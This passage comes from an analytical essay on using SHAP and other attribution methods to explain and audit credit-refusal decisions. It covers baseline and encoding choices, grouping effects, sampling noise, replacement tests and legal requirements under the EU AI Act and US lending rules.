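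The Court's suggestion also has limits. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that telling people what would have changed a decision is an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the calculation. An applicant who learns that 15% utilization would have led to approval still doesn't know whether the recorded 80% is correct. The separate right to see the data lets applicants check it for errors, but doesn't let them check the calculation.

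*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, built with different logic. This is true of LIME, which fits a second, simpler model, but not of exact single-baseline or marginal Shapley values, which the software calculates from the original model's outputs. If a challenge to a SHAP explanation fails to address the actual decision, the more likely reason is that the firm chose an unsuitable baseline or scale, or estimated the values poorly.

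Sovrano and colleagues offer the strongest reply to the sceptics. They compared ten explanation methods with what the AI Act requires, rating each from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether it identifies only features that influence the output. They then weighted the ratings by how strongly they thought each provision demanded the property. SHAP had the highest overall score for Article 86, at 0.80 out of 1, and the runner-up scored 0.68. SHAP also came first for the provisions on instructions and human oversight (0.84) and on technical documentation (0.76).

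The ratings are judgements based on published research, not new measurements, and Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. They gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability because its attributions are usually stable for a fixed model and input, but they acknowledge elsewhere that the choice of background data affects the results. This sensitivity might justify a lower rating, given how often the leading reason changed in the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov. However, SHAP would still have the highest score for Article 86, at 0.71, if its stability rating were cut to 2.

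So SHAP may well be the best general method available but still be poorly suited to a letter to an applicant. Sovrano and colleagues similarly suggest keeping SHAP results in the technical file and adding simpler rules or examples of changed inputs for people who need a short explanation. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) considers explanation methods legally necessary for contesting automated decisions, but insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight.

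### What supervisors need to know about a model

A bank supervisor needs to know whether the bank understands and controls its model, and an explanation written for one customer can't show that. *Managing explanations*, the 2025 Bank for International Settlements paper, raises the concern that nobody may be able to assess a model's results critically. *SAFE White Paper 116*, from a financial research institute in Frankfurt, describes a similar problem with opaque credit scores, which make it hard to spot a wrong score and correct or override it.

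SHAP can help with part of this by revealing that a model uses an input missing from the bank's documentation, or that a feature often pushes scores in an unexpected direction. It can't show whether staff would recognise a bad score or have the authority to override it. Górski, citing a paper from Germany's central bank, says that explanation methods give only a limited view of how an algorithm reaches its conclusions. Engineers can use this approximate view to look for bugs or biases, a more modest purpose than proving that a model is sound.

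The AI Act's documentation rules also require more than feature rankings for individual applicants. As Sovrano and colleagues read the Act, the technical file must describe the whole model in detail before the firm uses it, while Article 86 calls for a short explanation of one decision after it is made. Neither their list of required properties nor the text of Article 86 specifies a baseline or an output scale.

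American supervisors have not settled these choices with binding rules either. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, notes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that recent federal guidance did not set rules for banks' use of AI, but he argues that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is also giving examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Without a binding rule, two banks could use different baselines for similar models, and an examiner who compared their rankings could mistake the difference in method for a difference in lending.

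PYMNTS also reports a November warning from the Federal Reserve, linked to Governor Michael Barr, that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair practices. An attribution can show that such a record lowered someone's score, but not where the lender got it. A borrower's rights after a refusal depend partly on that source. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it. An examiner would have to trace the record through the bank's files, regardless of where rent ranked among the reasons.

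## What an auditor must fix, and how to test a ranking

An examiner can't compare two banks' rankings, or repeat either calculation, without knowing how each bank produced its numbers. A note that says "SHAP values for the credit model" leaves out most of what the examiner needs. To let someone else get the same attributions for the same applicant, a firm would have to record all of the following:

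| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model that made the decision, and the cutoff in force that day |
| Value function | Single baseline, marginal or conditional, with the estimation method if conditional |
| Baseline data | The actual records, not a description of them |
| Output scale | Log-odds, probability or decision, and the scale used for averaging |
| Grouping | Which features the calculation switches together |
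| Encoding | The form in which each feature enters the calculation, such as age in years or in bands |
| Estimator | The routine, the software version and all its settings, including defaults |
| Sample size | How many baseline records and combinations of features the software evaluated |
| Seed | The number that starts the random sampling |

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) gives a good example of such a record. The study used KernelSHAP to explain a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Patel reports 40 baseline records, 1,500 sampled combinations of features per explanation, attributions on the probability scale and version 0.54.1 of the SHAP software. Patel also took a digital fingerprint of every split and output value in the forest, and checked that the fingerprint was the same after the last explanation.

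Default settings belong in the record because they can affect how an auditor reads a result. By default, KernelSHAP may first select a subset of features and give the others an attribution of exactly zero. An auditor who saw a zero for postcode might conclude that the model ignores postcodes, when the software had dropped a small contribution. Patel turned this option off. Patel also used real people as the baseline instead of averaged profiles, because an average of occupation codes does not correspond to any occupation.

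### Who chooses the settings

The firm under investigation has usually chosen the settings already. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this situation, where the parties' interests conflict, from one where everyone wants the same thing. A developer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available. A lender writing to a refused applicant has reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use the letter to challenge the refusal. The lender also has little to lose if the applicant comes to distrust it, since the two may never deal with each other again.

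The firm trains the model and chooses the explanation method, its parameters and the reference data. The applicant can't check the result against a true explanation, because there is no uniquely correct way to divide a complex model's output among its features. Bordt and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter by applying four methods to one person's income prediction from one gradient-boosted model. SHAP gave a large share to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE, which searches for altered profiles that would reverse the prediction, gave the most weight to the ninth. A firm can also deliberately manipulate explanations.

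Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations, such as Shapley attributions, are unsuitable for the transparency that the law seeks when interests conflict. That seems right for a letter that the applicant has to take on trust. An auditor with access to the model can instead choose the settings and repeat the calculation, although Bordt and colleagues argue that someone with that much access would usually do better to test the decisions directly. This is a fair point about many audit questions, but when a model has too many features to test every combination, attributions can still help the auditor choose what to test.

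Auditors should choose their settings before they see any rankings, because they too may prefer the result they expected. Patel fixed the settings, measures and thresholds in a file before examining the final results, and an auditor could do the same.

### Two studies of encoding that seem to disagree

Even after an auditor fixes the main choices, a ranking can depend on how someone prepared the data. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied models that use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age had the largest attribution, 0.99, when the calculation used age in years. When they kept the same model but sorted ages into 12 bands and used the median age in each band, the attribution fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place.

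Hwang and colleagues also trained new models on ages grouped into bands. Age's rank shifted by as many as 20 places for some people, and it often fell three to five places where it had ranked first. They recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model.

Patel's results on rankings look much more reassuring. Patel kept one model fixed and explained its predictions for 120 people, first with age in years and then with age grouped into three, five or ten bands. The median rank correlation between a person's original and new feature rankings never fell below 0.979, and the typical person kept the same top three features in every version. But the size of age's attribution changed by up to 59 times the sampling noise (the change from rerunning the software with a different seed).

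The figure of 59 is high mainly because the noise was tiny. Rerunning the software typically moved age's attribution by 0.04 percentage points of probability. Sorting ages into three bands of equal width moved it by about 2 points, or roughly 5% of the combined size of all the attributions. With ten bands, the change was only two to three times the noise.

A rank correlation can also stay high when one feature moves a long way. In a ranking of 12 features, moving one feature down two places gives a correlation of 0.979. Moving it from first to fifth, as happened to age in Hwang and colleagues' example, still gives 0.93. In Patel's study, the three-band version changed age's rank for 80% of people.

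The remaining difference comes largely from what the two studies counted. The 20-place shifts are the extreme cases, while Patel reports medians. Those shifts also came from retrained models, so the model changed along with the encoding. Hwang and colleagues gave each category of a feature such as occupation its own column, which gave age many more ranks to move through, while Patel treated occupation as one feature. The studies are therefore compatible. Banding usually leaves most of a ranking intact, but it can move the banded feature, here age, which is the one that matters to an auditor investigating age discrimination.

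Another problem is that a single fact about a person gets two attributions if a model has one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". Hwang and colleagues add up the columns' attributions to get the total for the feature.

Patel proves that banding the input to a fixed model has the same effect on KernelSHAP as replacing the applicant's age and the baseline ages with the values that represent their bands. With three equal bands, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29.2 years old, so KernelSHAP explains the prediction for a 29.2-year-old instead of the one for the actual applicant. To explain a past decision, the auditor should therefore use the values that the model received at the time. These are ages in years if the model used years, or the lender's bands if the lender trained the model on bands. In the second case, the auditor can separately ask why the lender chose those bands.

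### Sampling and retraining

An auditor can easily measure sampling noise by repeating the calculation with several seeds and changing nothing else. The auditor then treats two features as tied if the difference between them is within that noise. Redrawing the baseline records is also worthwhile, since a few dozen people may represent thousands of applicants poorly.

Grouping features can eliminate part of the noise. Patel's 12 features form 4,096 combinations, of which the software sampled 1,500 for each explanation. Six groups form only 64 combinations, so the software can evaluate all of them. The only source of random variation is then the choice of baseline records.

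Retraining raises a different issue, because it produces a new model. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, the 100 models of credit card default had identical settings and differed only in their random seeds. They predicted about equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. The study measured how far the models agreed on the order of features with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings:

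| Features compared | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| All 79 | 0.98 |
| The top five | 0.93 |
| Six mid-ranked features | 0.34 |

The overall figure is high partly because any two models will rank the credit limit above a code almost nobody has. The figure of 0.34 understates typical agreement because the study picked the six features whose ranks varied most, including the repayment-status feature that ranged from 15th to 61st. All the rankings are averages over many accounts, so they don't show how often an individual applicant's reasons would change.

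This variation hardly matters for one past refusal, because only one of the possible models made that decision. It matters more if a lender claims that its lending generally depends more on one feature than another. If the order of those features changes whenever the lender retrains the model, the claim applies only to one training run.

According to the study, lenders should run extra checks before using mid-ranked features in explanations to customers. But under Regulation B, if such a feature is a principal reason for a decision, a US lender can't omit it just because it might have ranked lower in another model.

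### Why a group's share may not equal the sum of its parts

An auditor will often want to group features that describe the same thing. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, limit and utilization as one item because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Replacing one of the three without the others would create a record that no applicant could have.

A group's Shapley value can differ from the total of its members' values. Suppose a model adds 6 to the log-odds only when features A, B and C are all present. Treated separately, each feature gets 2. If A and B are grouped, the group and C split the 6 equally and get 3 each. Grouping therefore lowers the combined value of A and B from 4 to 3, although the model and applicant are the same.

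More generally, suppose t features share a joint effect and m of them are in the same group. Their combined share changes from

$$\frac{m}{t}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{1}{t-m+1}$$

The two fractions are equal if the group contains all t features or only one of them. The total therefore changes only when a joint effect involves at least two features inside the group and at least one outside it.

The first refused applicant has high utilization (A), a short credit history (B) and a recent delinquency (C). Grouping A and B gives them a value of 4 on the log-odds scale, the sum of their separate values of 2 each, because their joint effect involves no other feature. Grouping still changes which item ranks first, because C's value of 3 is higher than either separate value but lower than the group's.

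On the probability scale, grouping A and B also changes the total attributed to them, because converting log-odds to probability makes their effect depend on whether C is present. Treated separately, A and B together account for 49 percentage points of the rise in default probability. Treated as a group, they account for 40, and C's share grows from 23 points to 33.

A firm could therefore change its leading reason by redrawing the groups. It is better to group fields by the formulas that link them, or by the reasons the lender would give a customer, than by how the resulting chart looks.

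### Reporting only the order that survives

A sensible procedure starts from the audit question and works towards the settings:

1. Write down the question, the decision it concerns and the cutoff that applied.
2. List every specification that would be a defensible way to answer it.
3. Calculate the attributions under each one, and measure the sampling noise.
4. Report that one feature ranks above another only if it does so every time, by more than the noise.

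If D is the list of defensible specifications and $\varepsilon_s$ is the noise under specification s, the auditor reports feature i above feature j only when

$$\phi_i^{(s)}-\phi_j^{(s)}>\varepsilon_s\quad\text{for every } s\in D$$

The result may be a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no reported ranking.

The hard part is deciding which settings are defensible. Shanklin and colleagues suggest justifying a choice by what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves. For a US credit notice, these grounds support a reference profile near the cutoff. An auditor can apply them to the other settings too. A choice that none of them supports should not be on the list just because the software offers it.

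Suppose the auditor asks why the applicant with features A, B and C has a higher estimated risk than the reference profile. C has the largest attribution in log-odds and the smallest, by a small margin, in probability. Both are reasonable measures of risk, so the auditor can't rank C against A and B. They can still report that all three features raised the estimated risk and that A and B contributed equally.

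If the auditor instead asks what determined the refusal at a 10% cutoff, the decision is the right quantity to explain. A and B then tie, and C ranks below them with an attribution of zero. This narrower question produces a more complete ranking because it rules out the scales on which C ranks higher.

The procedure can also confirm a ranking. In the two-feature lending model, for an applicant at 95% utilization with one late payment, utilization leads in both comparisons that the CFPB accepts, by 2.1 against all applicants and by 0.6 against those who just passed. The auditor can therefore report that utilization ranks first. For the applicant at 80% utilization with two late payments, the leading feature differs between the two comparisons, so the procedure confirms neither order.

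It is uncertain how many rankings would survive in practice. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, changing the near-cutoff reference group left the leading reason unchanged for 68% of refused applicants. Adding more specifications could lower that share but not raise it. A firm therefore has an incentive to propose doubtful alternatives to a ranking it dislikes, and the auditor should require a reason for each one.

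Agreement between specifications is also limited evidence for a ranking, because they all use Shapley's formula and so divide joint effects among features in the same way. A ranking that stays the same under every baseline could still put the most useful correction last. To check for that, an auditor needs a test that doesn't use the formula.

### Changing the inputs and rerunning the model

The replacement test described for hiring decisions also works for refused loans. With a 10% cutoff, restoring utilization (A) to the reference value lowers the applicant's probability of default from 73% to 4.7%, which reverses the refusal. Restoring the credit history (B) has the same effect. Restoring only the delinquency (C), which has the largest attribution on log-odds, lowers the probability to 11.9%, and the lender would still refuse.

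The result depends on the cutoff, and changing one feature at a time may not be enough:

| Refuse above | Smallest sets of changes that reverse the refusal |
|---|---|
| 3% | A and C, or B and C |
| 10% | A, or B |
| 50% | A, or B, or C |

At 3%, an auditor who tested each feature separately would find that none could reverse the decision, and might wrongly conclude that none mattered. Sudjianto and Burakov prove a similar result about how much each part of a credit record reveals once the rest is known. If two fields record the same delinquency, neither adds anything to the other, so their separate contributions total zero. If two fields are informative only in combination, each gets credit for all of the information, so the total is twice the correct amount. Auditors should therefore test pairs and groups as well. The loan file used by Geng and colleagues has 24 features, so testing every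 single feature and every pair takes 24 and 276 replacements, compared with nearly 17 million combinations for an exact Shapley calculation.

An auditor running a replacement test must also choose the replacement values. In the two-feature model, the applicant has 80% utilization and two late payments, and the cutoff for approval is a 20% probability of default. Replacing the applicant's utilization with 30%, the average for all applicants, gives a probability of 31%. Using 25%, the average for approved applicants, gives 27%. If utilization were 15%, the lender would approve the application. An auditor who tried only the two averages would wrongly report that utilization could not have changed the decision.

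The auditor can try the whole range of values instead of choosing one, and report where the decision changes, which here is at about 15%. They also have to keep linked fields consistent. Lowering utilization without changing the balance or credit limit would test an impossible applicant, as some Shapley calculations do.

### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

Theory supports rerunning the model instead of inferring its behaviour from a ranking. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, no method of reading attributions alone can be guaranteed to predict the model's response to a small change in a feature better than random guessing. For example, an auditor who sees only the attributions might do no better than chance at telling whether slightly higher utilization would raise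 or lower the score.

The theorem covers SHAP and any other attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Second, when the model is a sum of curves, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's curve.

Two models can give an applicant's utilization the same attribution but respond differently when it falls. Suppose one model adds 0.04 to the log-odds for every percentage point of utilization. A second model adds the same amounts as the first at 30% and 80%, but its curve is flat between 60% and 90%. With a baseline of 30%, both models give an applicant at 80% an attribution of 2.0. Reducing utilization to 70% would lower the log-odds by 0.4 in the first model but not change them in the second. A third model's curve could pass through the same two points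 but slope downward at 80%, so a small reduction in utilization would make the score worse.

The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the baseline includes values outside that range. When the training data serve as the baseline, one record outside the range is enough.
- The possible models include enough functions made of straight-line pieces to combine almost any behaviour near the applicant with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

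Linear models are an exception, because their behaviour at one point determines their behaviour everywhere. Boosted trees produce steps instead of sloping lines, so the assumption as stated doesn't directly cover them.

The guarantee is also worst-case, since it requires a reading that works for every model in the class. Attributions may be much more reliable for a particular lender's model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets. They recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model many times, as a replacement test does.

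Some uses of attributions in an audit remain valid despite the theorem. For example, an exact, non-zero marginal attribution for postcode proves that the model uses postcode, though it does not prove that a small change in postcode would affect this applicant.

Günther and colleagues reach a related conclusion by testing whether an explanation is informative. They measure the complexity of a set of models by how well it can fit random labels. SHAP fails the test for deep trees and passes it for shallow ones. The result for deep trees assumes exact marginal SHAP values, so better estimation would not help. Their main results concern a single explanation for one person.

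The positive result for shallow trees offers limited reassurance about credit models, because a boosted model adds up many trees. The 100 trees of depth five in the credit card study could amount to a single tree up to 500 levels deep. Correlation can cause trouble even in simple models. In one of the paper's examples, two features are always equal, and SHAP is uninformative because the model can output anything for combinations that never occur. Fields in a credit file that are linked by a formula come close to this situation.

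These results apply to someone who has only the explanation. This is usually true of applicants, and may be true of auditors if the firm gives them only charts. Günther and colleagues suggest that firms also disclose facts about the model, such as how simple it is. Being able to run the model is even more useful to an auditor.

### Choosing a method by the question

Other methods also require choices, but they answer different questions:

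| Method | Question it answers | What someone must still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution | How does the gap between this score and a reference divide among the features? | Value function, baseline, scale and grouping |
| Replacement test | Would the decision change if these features had these values? | The values, and which features change together |
| Counterfactual explanation | What changes would lead to a different decision? | How to measure the size of a change, and which features may change |
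| Additive model | How does each feature affect everyone's score? | The shape of the curves, before training |
| Outcome statistics | Do groups receive different decisions? | The groups, the period and the measure |

A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant an altered profile that would have received the other decision. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if no smaller change, in any direction, would reverse the decision. A strong counterfactual is informative even for very complex models, because it guarantees that everyone within a certain distance of the applicant would also be refused. A weak counterfactual is just one profile with the opposite decision. Practical software produces weak ones, because it searches nearby and stops when it finds something suitable. An applicant told that 15% utilization would have led to approval therefore can't assume that 20% would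 have failed, unless someone has checked.

With an additive model, a firm can avoid much of the problem by publishing the curve for each feature. The curves apply to every applicant and don't depend on a baseline. A SHAP chart is a poor substitute even here, because each attribution is the height of a curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height, which gives little information about the rest of the curve. Günther and colleagues prove that a single SHAP explanation of an additive model is uninformative if the model's curves can have any number of steps.

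Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone unwilling to give firms discretion over explanations should require models of this more restricted kind. An additive model can't represent interactions, which may make its predictions worse. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* cites a comparison on 1.3 million LendingClub loans in which gradient boosting classified 80% correctly and logistic regression 66%. That gap probably overstates the loss in accuracy, since an additive model can use curves where plain logistic regression uses straight lines. An auditor could ask a lender that objects to the restriction to measure the difference on its own applicants.

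Outcome statistics, such as the impact ratios used in hiring audits, can't identify the feature responsible for a disparity, but they don't depend on the firm's choice of baseline, scale or software.
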